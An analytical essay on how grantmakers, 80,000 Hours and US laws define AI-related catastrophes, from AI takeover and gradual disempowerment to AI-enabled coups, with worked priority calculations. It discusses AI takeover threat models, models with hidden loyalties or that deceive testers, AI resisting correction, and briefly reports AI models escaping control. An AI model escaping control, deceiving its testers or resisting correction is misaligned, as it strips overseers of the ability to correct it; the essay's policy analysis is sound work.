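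### Broad aims

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, a call for work on AI governance that closed in January 2026, warns that AI could soon cause "catastrophic harm", for example if people misuse it or lose control of it. An earlier version, from when the funder was called Open Philanthropy, was more specific. It listed the "permanent disempowerment or extinction of humanity" by misaligned AI, AI that helps to develop weapons of mass destruction, and technological change so rapid that it disrupts society, perhaps irreversibly.

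Like the AI Impacts survey question, the list groups disempowerment with extinction, so applicants don't have to estimate how many people would survive. Gradual disempowerment fits better under irreversible disruption, since it could happen even if every AI does what its owner wants. A dictator's use of obedient AI would presumably count as misuse.

Coefficient Giving's call for proposals has six areas, divided by type of work, including law, company policy and international governance. A lawyer could therefore propose a project on either AI takeover or permanent dictatorship under the same heading. The funder's broad description of catastrophic outcomes mentions a dramatic slowdown in living standards, but none of the six areas is about stagnation. Its separate call for technical research, *Request for Proposals* (2025), published under its former name, Open Philanthropy, concentrates on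 AI systems that pursue the wrong goals.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and other donors. The organisers of its 2026 grants want a future in which "sentient beings, including humanity and beyond, survive and flourish". The fund doesn't divide its main grant round by the two factors in MacAskill and Trammell's model, though its name resembles them. The round has a general track and two smaller ones called Freedom and Fairness. Readers can't tell from these names which projects are meant to prevent a permanent loss, because many ordinary injustices threaten freedom and fairness, as a permanent dictatorship would.

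In 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund stated a similarly broad aim, to "positively influence the long-term trajectory of civilization", which could cover all seven test outcomes. It planned to pursue this aim mainly by addressing global catastrophic risks. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, wrote in a reply to *Does the Long-Term Future Fund provide funding for anything besides AI* (2025) that it rarely supported anything outside AI and biosecurity.

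The fund closed in 2026. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, will mostly try to reduce global catastrophic risks from AI. EA Funds, which runs it, includes "post-AGI governance" in that work. This suggests the managers would consider a project about who holds power after AI can do most jobs, even if nobody is expected to die. The new fund also accepts applications on "flourishing futures" and on whether AI systems are sentient, but expects these to be a small minority of its grants.

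### A separate programme for concentrated power

Longview Philanthropy's general aims are also broad. Its *Grantmaking* describes the organisation's purpose as positively influencing the long-term future and counts future generations equally with people alive today. Its *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future* gives a narrower aim, making "a major global catastrophe" less likely. Its examples are engineered pandemics, misused AI and nuclear war between great powers. A reader could easily take this to mean disasters with many deaths.

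Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* covers a catastrophe that could happen without anyone dying. The call, which closed in July 2026, was for work to stop AI from giving a small group "durable control over the lives of everyone else".

"Durable" is a weaker condition than "permanent". Longview is concerned about a global regime that could last for many generations. A dictatorship that lasted 200 years and then fell would probably qualify, though by Bostrom's definition it would not be an existential catastrophe if humanity recovered. But the programme is also narrower than existential risk in one way, because it doesn't cover AI systems that seize power for themselves. Longview asked applicants to focus on concentrated power rather than neighbouring subjects such as AI safety.

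The subjects overlap, though. One of the call's twelve priority areas is detecting secret loyalties in AI models. Reliable training records could help investigators find a loyalty that an employee inserted, and might also help them understand a harmful goal that nobody intended. Another area is oversight of AI in government, which could make a takeover harder for both a president and an AI. A third includes the danger that governments will live on income from AI and stop depending on their citizens, which is part of the argument that gradual disempowerment is a risk.

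Some measures could reduce one risk and increase another. Nationalising AI development might make it easier for a government to slow the work down and test for misalignment, but it would put a few officials in control of the technology. Longview warns that nationalisation could concentrate power. It also asks applicants to consider whether their projects could increase other extreme risks, such as those from power-seeking AI.

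### Separate places in a ranking

80,000 Hours has ranked risks from AI as its top problem since 2016. For most of that time, its main article on the subject was about AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests. In June 2025 it added AI-enabled power grabs as a separate problem near the top of its list (*Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*, 2025).

The new entry replaced a lower-ranked one called "risks of stable totalitarianism". The new name described the event that might create a lasting regime rather than the regime itself. 80,000 Hours made the change partly because a small group could gain dangerous amounts of control without being totalitarian in the usual sense. Like Longview's definition, the new entry includes some outcomes that people could eventually reverse.

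80,000 Hours now calls the problem "extreme power concentration" and ranks it second, after power-seeking AI. Its emerging priorities include gradual disempowerment and "s-risks", or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Its profile of gradual disempowerment says the process could be an existential catastrophe but acknowledges disagreement about how serious it is. Stagnation is not listed among its core problems or its emerging priorities.

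The entries on power concentration and gradual disempowerment overlap. *New 80k problem profile*, a summary of the article on power concentration, lists the falling value of human labour as one of the causes, and this is also the main cause of gradual disempowerment. The two risks differ in whether control ends up with a few people or with nobody in particular, which may not be clear until late in the process.

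Ranking problems separately lets 80,000 Hours recommend one that is less likely, or less harmful, than AI takeover. It compares problems by their scale, how neglected they are and how solvable they are. For example, if concentrated power accounts for a third as much expected harm as AI takeover but has only a tenth as many people working on it, an extra person would do about 3.3 times as much good by working on concentrated power. This assumes that the two problems are equally solvable and that each doubling of the workforce solves the same share of a problem. 80,000 Hours thinks neglect might make concentrated power the better choice for some people, though it says the problem could turn out to be less pressing than it seems.

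The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that also makes grants, goes further and specialises in s-risks. One of its concerns is conflict between powerful AI systems, which might threaten to cause enormous suffering to achieve their goals. In terms of the expected-loss formula, it aims to prevent outcomes whose value is far below zero. An AI takeover that left people comfortable would be a much lower priority for it, even if most of the future's potential value were lost.

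### Few probabilities and no published weights

The organisations rarely say how likely they think each outcome is. In its call on concentrated power, Longview says it lacks detailed forecasts, and says only that hard-to-reverse steps towards such concentration could plausibly happen within five years. Zach Freitas-Groff is one of its AI programme officers, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*. His estimates from past cases cover extinction and control by AI, but not control by a small group of humans.

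Longview Philanthropy's *Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* cites the 14% mean probability of an "extremely bad" effect from the 2022 AI Impacts survey, not the lower 2023 figure. It also warns against letting "a malicious or reckless actor" determine the world's long-term path, but nobody knows how much of the 14% reflects that risk.

In an earlier profile, 80,000 Hours guessed that AI had around a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within 100 years. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026), also from 80,000 Hours, counts both extinction and equally severe, permanent disempowerment as existential. A single figure for both outcomes can't explain why the organisation ranks power-seeking AI first and power concentration second.

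80,000 Hours used to score problems numerically. According to Arden, in *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, it stopped because its views weren't really based on the calculations, and because the scores made the ranking look more precise than it was. Arden, who had the final say on an earlier version of the list, described surveying staff and outside advisers and then combining their opinions without a formula. The previous ranking also had a large influence. Many of the advisers shared the organisation's values, partly because such people were keener to help.

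80,000 Hours' *Our list of the most pressing world problems* says its current ranking is almost certainly wrong in some respects and explains how the ranking depends on values. Readers who don't give weight to future generations or animals might still put AI and pandemics first if they expect AGI by 2030, because both could kill people alive today. The page doesn't rank concentrated power for those readers. They might place it lower if they think a dictator would let most people live.

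The rankings of different organisations aren't independent evidence. 80,000 Hours draws on advice from Coefficient Giving and Forethought, and Forethought says its research was one of the main influences on the new list.

Funders also rely on judgement. Coefficient Giving's reviewers consider whether a project could reduce the likelihood or severity of a global catastrophe, but its call for proposals gives no formula for comparing one catastrophe with another. Longview recommends a grant if at least two members of its team think it exceptional. It makes numerical predictions about what a grant will achieve, but these are not estimates of how much the grant would reduce the chance of a dictatorship.

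The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses an algorithm called the S-Process. The Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* describes a version in which evaluators rank projects and donors choose how much to trust each evaluator. If two donors want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. For a $300,000 project, a donor giving away $10 million would pay $200,000 and one giving away $5 million would pay $100,000. The algorithm combines people's priorities, but an evaluator who fears extinction and one who fears dictatorship can rank the same project highly for different reasons.

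### Where laws set the line

The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in 2022 as part of a defence bill, defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". A permanent AI takeover that people survived would not meet this definition. It might still be a global catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The Act requires the government to assess both kinds of risk, so the narrow definition of "existential" doesn't by itself exclude survivable disasters from the assessment.

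California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, sets a much lower threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of several things the law lists, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

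A low threshold can stand in for sudden extinction but works poorly for gradual disempowerment, which may involve no single incident, injury or unlawful loss of property. SB 53 also excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government. If a president used AI to gain permanent power through laws passed by Congress, SB 53's definition might never apply.

The table compares these definitions with the scope of three organisations' work. For Coefficient Giving, it uses both versions of the AI governance call.

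| Outcome | Coefficient Giving: AI governance | Longview: power concentration | 80,000 Hours: ranked problems | US Act: existential risk | SB 53: catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI kills everyone | Yes | No | Yes, as power-seeking AI | Yes | Yes, if the model does something on the list |
| 2. AI rules, people live comfortably | Yes, if permanent | No | Yes, as power-seeking AI | No | Only if the takeover causes enough harm |
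| 3. Control passes to AI gradually | Probably, as irreversible disruption | Only if a few people gain control | Yes, as gradual disempowerment | No | No |
| 4. A small group rules permanently | Probably, as misuse | Yes | Yes, as extreme power concentration | No | Only if a listed incident causes enough harm |
| 5. Civilisation stays near today's level | Not mentioned | Only if concentrated power causes it | No separate entry | No | No |
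| 6. Collapse without recovery | Yes, if AI causes it | No | Yes, through war, pandemics or AI misuse | Only if people die out | Yes, if a listed incident causes it |
| 7. Deliberate handover to AI successors | Unclear | No, unless a few people impose it | Unclear | No, while people survive | No |

### Why spending is hard to count

Funders usually publish totals by subject. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) found that the Survival and Flourishing Fund allocated $34.33 million that year, including about $29 million for AI and $2.5 million for biosecurity. The breakdown doesn't show how much of the $29 million was for preventing extinction. A breakdown by track wouldn't show this either, because all three tracks of the main round consider every eligible application, according to the fund's *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*.

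General support for an organisation is even harder to classify. Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy* records a grant of $15,961,273 to Longview in October 2024, under the heading "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". Longview works on AI, nuclear weapons and biosecurity, and has since added its call on concentrated power. The grant record does not show how much of the money supported each area.

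It is also hard to tell much about spending from calls for proposals. Longview expected typical grants on concentrated power to start at between $100,000 and $2 million a year. One typical grant in each of its twelve priority areas could therefore cost between $1.2 million and $24 million a year in total.

Even a funder that knew exactly what each project did would have to decide how to divide its spending between extinction and non-extinction catastrophes. Suppose it spends $60 million on alignment research, $35 million on training and general support, and $5 million on preventing AI-enabled coups. Only the $5 million is clearly for preventing a non-extinction catastrophe. But if a quarter of AI takeovers would cause extinction, as Greenblatt guesses, then three-quarters of the takeovers that alignment research prevents would have left survivors. Dividing the alignment money in that proportion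 adds $45 million to the non-extinction spending, for a total of $50 million.

If the funder instead divides the money in proportion to the harm prevented, and extinction is twice as bad as a takeover that people survive, survivable takeovers account for 60% of the harm and the total falls to $41 million. None of these figures includes a share of the $35 million for training and general support, which might help with every outcome.

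Adding up what each fund gave away would also count some of the same dollars two or three times, because some funds give to other funds. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) explains that its fund has passed donations on to Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, which both then made their own grants. The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million. As it closed, it set aside about $0.9 million for the Transformative AI Fund, which will give the money to other projects.

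A funder may make few grants in an area because it receives few applications, even if it considers the area important. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* says it expects to make few grants on flourishing futures and digital sentience because it expects few applications. If more researchers applied, its spending on those subjects could rise without any change in how it weighs them against extinction.

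## How the choice of outcomes changes research priorities

Christiano's 2023 estimates show how much a donor's or researcher's choice between projects depends on which outcomes they count. His figures were 22% for an AI takeover (with most humans dying in half of those cases), 9% for mass death from other causes and 15% for other permanent failures. Suppose the same amount of money would cut any one of these three risks by a tenth. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

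| Work | Gain if only mass death counts | Gain if every permanent loss counts |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing AI takeover | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Preventing mass death from other causes | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Preventing other permanent failures | 0 | 1.5 |

Preventing AI takeover ranks first whether someone counts only mass death or every permanent loss. Preventing other permanent failures, such as dictatorship, ranks second under the broader count but has no value under the narrower one. A donor who switches from the narrower count to the broader one therefore has a reason to move money from biosecurity to preventing dictatorship, even if their forecasts haven't changed.

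Different costs could reverse this result, and nobody knows the costs to within a factor of two. If cutting the other permanent failures by a tenth costs twice as much, the original sum gains only 0.75 points on the broad count, and this work comes last again. If it costs half as much, the sum gains 3 points and the work comes first.

The number of people already working on each problem is a rough guide to how much an extra person would help. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and only tens on many other risks. Suppose that 50 people work on other permanent failures, and that doubling the workforce on any problem cuts its risk by a tenth. On the broad count, 1,000 extra people working on takeover would cut the risk by 2.2 points, or 0.0022 points per person. Fifty extra people working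 on the other failures would cut it by 1.5 points, or 0.03 points per person, about 14 times as much.

That is probably too optimistic about a new field, where people first have to find out what would help. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, commenting on *New 80k problem profile*, wanted ten times as many people working on concentrated power by 2027, but expected "rough going for the first 50 people".

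The table also treats each risk separately, although a world that avoids an AI takeover might still end up under a dictator. In a forum comment, MacAskill imagined someone who gives takeover a 90% chance and expects other problems to halve the value of the future if there is no takeover. The expected value of the future is then 5% of what it could be. Eliminating the takeover risk would raise it to 50%, while halving both the takeover risk and the loss from other problems would raise it only to 41%. If the chance of takeover is 20% instead, halving both helps more, raising the expected value from 40% to 67.5%, while eliminating takeover raises it only to 50%. MacAskill thinks that even in his example, halving both problems is probably easier than eliminating one.

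### Work that gains from a broad count

Preventing AI-enabled coups is the clearest example of work that gains priority when non-extinction catastrophes are counted, since a dictator might keep nearly everyone alive. In a Forethought essay on improving the future, MacAskill suggests several other examples but warns that many of his ideas may turn out to be misguided or harmful.

One way to keep mistakes from becoming permanent by default is to make new laws and institutions temporary. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should expire after 19 years. The countries that founded Intelsat, the first global satellite network, began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Governments could do the same with laws on AI rights or a joint project to build AGI. But if a law that limits a ruler's power also expires, the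 ruler may be able to block its renewal.

Research on better ways of making collective decisions also becomes a higher priority when non-extinction catastrophes are counted. Suppose 40% of voters prefer candidate A, 35% prefer B and 25% prefer C. If each person votes for one candidate, A wins, even if the other 60% dislike A. If people can approve of more than one candidate and C's supporters also approve of B, B wins with 60%. The choice of voting system could have very long-lasting effects if countries set up new institutions to govern advanced AI, because the people who win under one system have little reason to change it.

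Space governance has few specialists, so a small number of researchers might make a difference. MacAskill suggests that new treaties include a clause making travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. Restrictions could also take effect only once the space economy reaches a certain size, such as 1% of the Earth's. Governments might accept such a rule because they don't expect it to matter soon, though they may not bother to discuss it for the same reason.

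Research on digital minds could affect most of the beings who ever live, if AIs can be conscious and eventually outnumber people. MacAskill thinks researchers have concentrated on whether AIs are conscious and how to treat them well, and that they should also consider whether AIs should own property or vote. Paying AIs for their work might give them less reason to seize power, but giving them too many rights too early might make it easier for them to take control.

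A broad count also makes it more important to give AI good values in case it takes over. Suppose better training prevents no takeovers but raises the value of the resulting futures from zero to 10% of the best feasible future. With a 22% chance of takeover, the expected gain is 2.2 percentage points, the same as from preventing a tenth of takeovers. Someone who counts only deaths would see no gain unless the better values also kept people alive.

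In his introduction to the series for Forethought, MacAskill proposes aiming for "viatopia", a condition from which society can find its own way to a very good future, rather than choosing one ideal future now and designing institutions to produce it. In viatopia, existential risk would be low, people with different moral views could flourish, and they would make major decisions thoughtfully. Preventing extinction contributes to this, and so does much of the work that a narrow count of outcomes leaves out.

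### Work that gains from a narrow count

Biosecurity becomes a higher priority when fewer kinds of outcome are counted, because an engineered pandemic could kill billions of people. Hutchinson also suggests that someone worried about extinction should prioritize misaligned AI over human misuse of AI, because human rulers usually have a use for other people.

Some measures could save lives without preventing a takeover. Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, points out that AIs might kill many people in failed attempts to seize power, for example by releasing a pandemic. If protective equipment saved most people in a tenth of the takeovers that would otherwise kill them, then on Christiano's figures the risk would fall by 1.1 percentage points for someone who counts only mass death, but would not change for someone who thinks a takeover destroys the future's value whether or not people survive.

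Biosecurity can still matter a lot when the count includes catastrophes short of extinction. MacAskill argues in the Forethought essay that a disaster that killed many people but not everyone could destroy existing democracies and leave the survivors less trusting and cooperative. Pandemics of this kind are also far more likely than ones that cause extinction. He therefore doubts that longtermists should automatically concentrate on the deadliest pandemics.

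### Work that serves both

Slowing AI development gives alignment researchers more time to prevent an AI takeover and governments more time to prevent a coup. The value of an extra six months depends on what people could do with it. MacAskill suggests that the value of slowing the period when AI rapidly improves itself rises at most with the logarithm of its length. Extending that period from six months to a year would then be worth at least as much as extending it from ten years to 20, and would be much easier.

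He reasons that people usually make the easiest progress first, and gain nothing more once they have solved a problem completely. But if an important problem takes 20 years to solve and half a solution is useless, a six-month delay gains almost nothing. Someone who thinks this about alignment or the rights of digital minds has a reason to hold out for a long pause rather than accept a short one.

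Protecting whistleblowers could also help with both risks. An employee might report that a model had deceived its testers, or that an executive had given it a hidden loyalty. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* makes a similar case for alignment audits, which make it harder for humans or AIs to tamper with an AI's goals. Its author, Rose Hadshar, thinks transparency about who uses which AI capabilities, and with how much computing power, might be a good way to address many routes to concentrated power.

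Measures like these look better on a broad count. Suppose an audit programme would cut the risks of takeover and of other permanent failures by 6% each. It would lower the counted risk by 1.32 + 0.9 = 2.22 points, slightly more than a project that cut takeover risk alone by 10%. If only mass death counts, the audit programme would lower it by 0.66 points and the other project by 1.1.

Concern about coups might also broaden political support for measures that reduce the risk of an AI takeover. In *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post introducing the 2025 report on the subject, Davidson suggests that people who see little evidence of misalignment might support slowing AI development because of the danger of coups. The slowdown would reduce takeover risk whatever their reason for supporting it.

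### When one kind of work undermines another

The most important conflict is over whether to merge the West's leading AI efforts into a single project. AI companies that compete to build AGI have an incentive to neglect safety, and merging them would reduce that incentive. It would also remove the rivals that might expose wrongdoing by the project's leaders, and leave the rest of the world with less access to advanced AI.

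Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes that merging Western projects into one is "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power, but stresses that this is very uncertain. A single project might move more slowly without Western competitors, or faster because it could combine their computing power. China might speed up in response. There would be fewer systems to secure, but foreign spies would have a more valuable target.

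Suppose a merger would cut Christiano's takeover risk by a tenth but raise the risk of other permanent failures from 15% to 18%. Two people who agreed on these effects could still disagree about whether to go ahead. Someone who counts only mass death would favour the merger, because it lowers that risk by 1.1 points. Someone who counts every permanent loss would oppose it, because the 3-point rise in other failures outweighs the 2.2-point fall in takeover risk.

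Better design might reduce the conflict. A central project could let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, and independent bodies could check how its leaders use the most powerful systems. But Forethought points out that these safeguards would depend on policy, whereas separate companies must offer good products to survive. A project that had become powerful enough might abandon the safeguards.

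Concentrated power could reduce other risks. If only one country had advanced AI, it would have no equal to fight a major war against and could keep AI from people who want to make biological weapons. 80,000 Hours replies that trying to reach that position could make a war more likely, since countries would take greater risks to avoid losing. Efforts to prevent a power grab can also backfire by giving ambitious people the idea of attempting one, and closer government oversight of AI companies might make it easier for officials to seize power.

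A broad count doesn't always favour sharing power, either. MacAskill describes a possibility he finds counterintuitive, in which the future is good only if several separate decisions all go well. If two independent groups each make one of two such decisions, and each has a 50% chance of getting it right, the chance of a good future is 25%. A single ruler with a 40% chance of getting both right would do better. But people who seek that much power may be wrong about their own judgement, and nobody could correct the ruler's mistakes. MacAskill generally prefers methods that distribute power and help people cooperate.

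The choice of outcomes also affects how AI itself should behave. A *corrigible* AI lets people correct it or shut it down, which reduces the risk of takeover, but if a dictator gives the instructions, it may help him stay in power. An AI with good values of its own might refuse, but it might also resist correction if those values turn out to be wrong. MacAskill thinks counting a broader range of outcomes makes good values more important relative to corrigibility, though he supports work on both.

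### Evidence that priorities have shifted

The 59 people surveyed at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security wanted, on average, more effort to go to non-extinction risks. They rated whether the field should direct more or fewer resources to each area, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The mean was +0.78 for preventing people from using AI to take over, +0.51 for improving futures in which humanity survives, and −0.14 for preventing misaligned AI from taking over.

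The negative figure came almost entirely from people who expected AGI after 2032. Those who expected it sooner leaned towards spending more on misaligned AI. This makes sense if they think little time is left to solve alignment, but someone with the same timeline could argue that little time is left to prevent a coup.

A critic thought the question was confusing. Some respondents might have assumed that total resources could grow, and asked for more of everything. Others might have assumed a fixed total, where more for one area means less for another. Suppose misaligned AI receives 90% of a fixed budget and a respondent thinks it should receive 80%. They would answer "less" even though they consider it by far the most important risk. A respondent with the same priorities who expected the budget to double would answer "more".

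MacAskill asked a clearer question in a separate poll at the summit, but only 16 people answered it. They ranked nine areas by where they would send a highly capable person who could work on anything. AI-enabled concentration of human power came first and misaligned AI second. AI's effect on people's reasoning and coordination tied for third with the governance of a world after AGI. Biosecurity came fifth, the wellbeing and rights of AIs seventh, and space governance last.

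The ranking suggests that these respondents did not simply adopt the whole broad agenda. They ranked space governance below biosecurity, even though it could affect nearly all the resources humanity will ever reach. They may have thought it less urgent, or doubted that anyone could influence it now. MacAskill warned that the sample was tiny and that people with particular views were probably more willing to take part.

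He also estimated that the effective altruism and AI safety communities still give AI safety 10 to 100 times as much money and labour as extreme concentration of human power. 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working on power concentration in 2025, and a LessWrong post also called *Extreme power concentration* names just three main organisations, including its author's own. So the summit respondents might have answered as they did to correct this imbalance, rather than because they think human takeover is the greater danger.

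In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson argues that the case for working on coups would be strong even if a human takeover were a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. If the two were equally likely and equally solvable, and AI takeover work had ten times the resources, an extra dollar would do about as much good on either problem. If AI takeover work had 100 times the resources, the dollar would do ten times as much good on coups.

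In May 2026 Hutchinson asked whether the shift was justified and found three good reasons for it. Alignment looked more promising than it had ten years earlier, because AI systems had become good at understanding what people want, and more people were working on the problem. AI was also improving quickly but not overnight, which might give ambitious people enough time to plan a power grab but governments too little time to stop them. And the US government seemed less willing to regulate AI or respect the separation of powers than people had expected.

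Hutchinson also found reasons that could explain the shift without justifying it. The struggle over OpenAI's board had made the danger of powerful AI executives more vivid, even to people who should already have expected it. Political division in the United States had made protecting democracy feel more urgent. Longtermists also had an incentive to emphasise concentrated power, because concern about it could unite them with people who doubted that AI would cause extinction. Hutchinson ended up somewhat more inclined to prioritise non-extinction risks, but worried that she was following the general mood without fully understanding the reasons for it.

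Her good reasons are mostly about which outcomes are likely, not how much they matter. Suppose better alignment halves Christiano's takeover risk to 11%. Cutting that risk by a tenth then gains 1.1 percentage points on the broad count, less than the 1.5 from the same cut to other permanent failures. If only mass death counts, it gains 0.55 points, less than the 0.9 from the same cut to other causes of mass death. The donor who uses the broad count would therefore move towards preventing coups, and the donor who counts only mass death would move towards biosecurity.

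Some news since May has been less encouraging about alignment, including the OpenAI models' escape in July and Christiano's warning in September. Someone who left work on AI takeover because alignment looked easier would have a reason to return.

### Whether it matters that people survive a takeover

Greenblatt and Christiano both think the chance of surviving an AI takeover makes little difference to what they should work on. Greenblatt writes for Redwood Research that whether a takeover has a 10% or a 90% chance of causing extinction "probably shouldn't alter your actions much". Christiano said the chance of everyone dying matters, but "doesn't matter very much to my personal prioritization". Their reason is that humans lose control of the future whether or not they survive, and both expect that future to be much worse.

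Whether people would survive an AI takeover doesn't change the priorities of someone who has already decided to prevent takeovers, because the same alignment research is useful either way. It also doesn't change the priorities of someone choosing between problems if they think a takeover would destroy nearly all the future's value. If the chance of takeover is 22%, as Christiano estimates, cutting it by a tenth gains 2.2 percentage points however many people survive.

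A donor who counts only extinction may not put preventing takeovers first. Cutting takeovers by a tenth lowers extinction risk by 0.22 percentage points if 10% of takeovers cause extinction, and by 1.98 points if 90% do. Preventing mass death from other causes lowers it by 0.9 points, assuming all those disasters would be extinctions. The donor should therefore prefer preventing those disasters unless at least 41% of takeovers cause extinction. Greenblatt's own guess is about 25%, which would favor preventing the other disasters.

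The chance that people survive a takeover can also change the order of priorities for those who care about the whole future, if they think a survivable takeover would leave something of value. Suppose half the future's value remains when people survive and none when they don't. Preventing a tenth of takeovers then gains 1.21 points if 10% of takeovers cause extinction, and 2.09 points if 90% do. If other permanent failures destroy all the future's value, preventing a tenth of them gains 1.5 points, which is more than preventing takeovers gains in the first case and less in the second.
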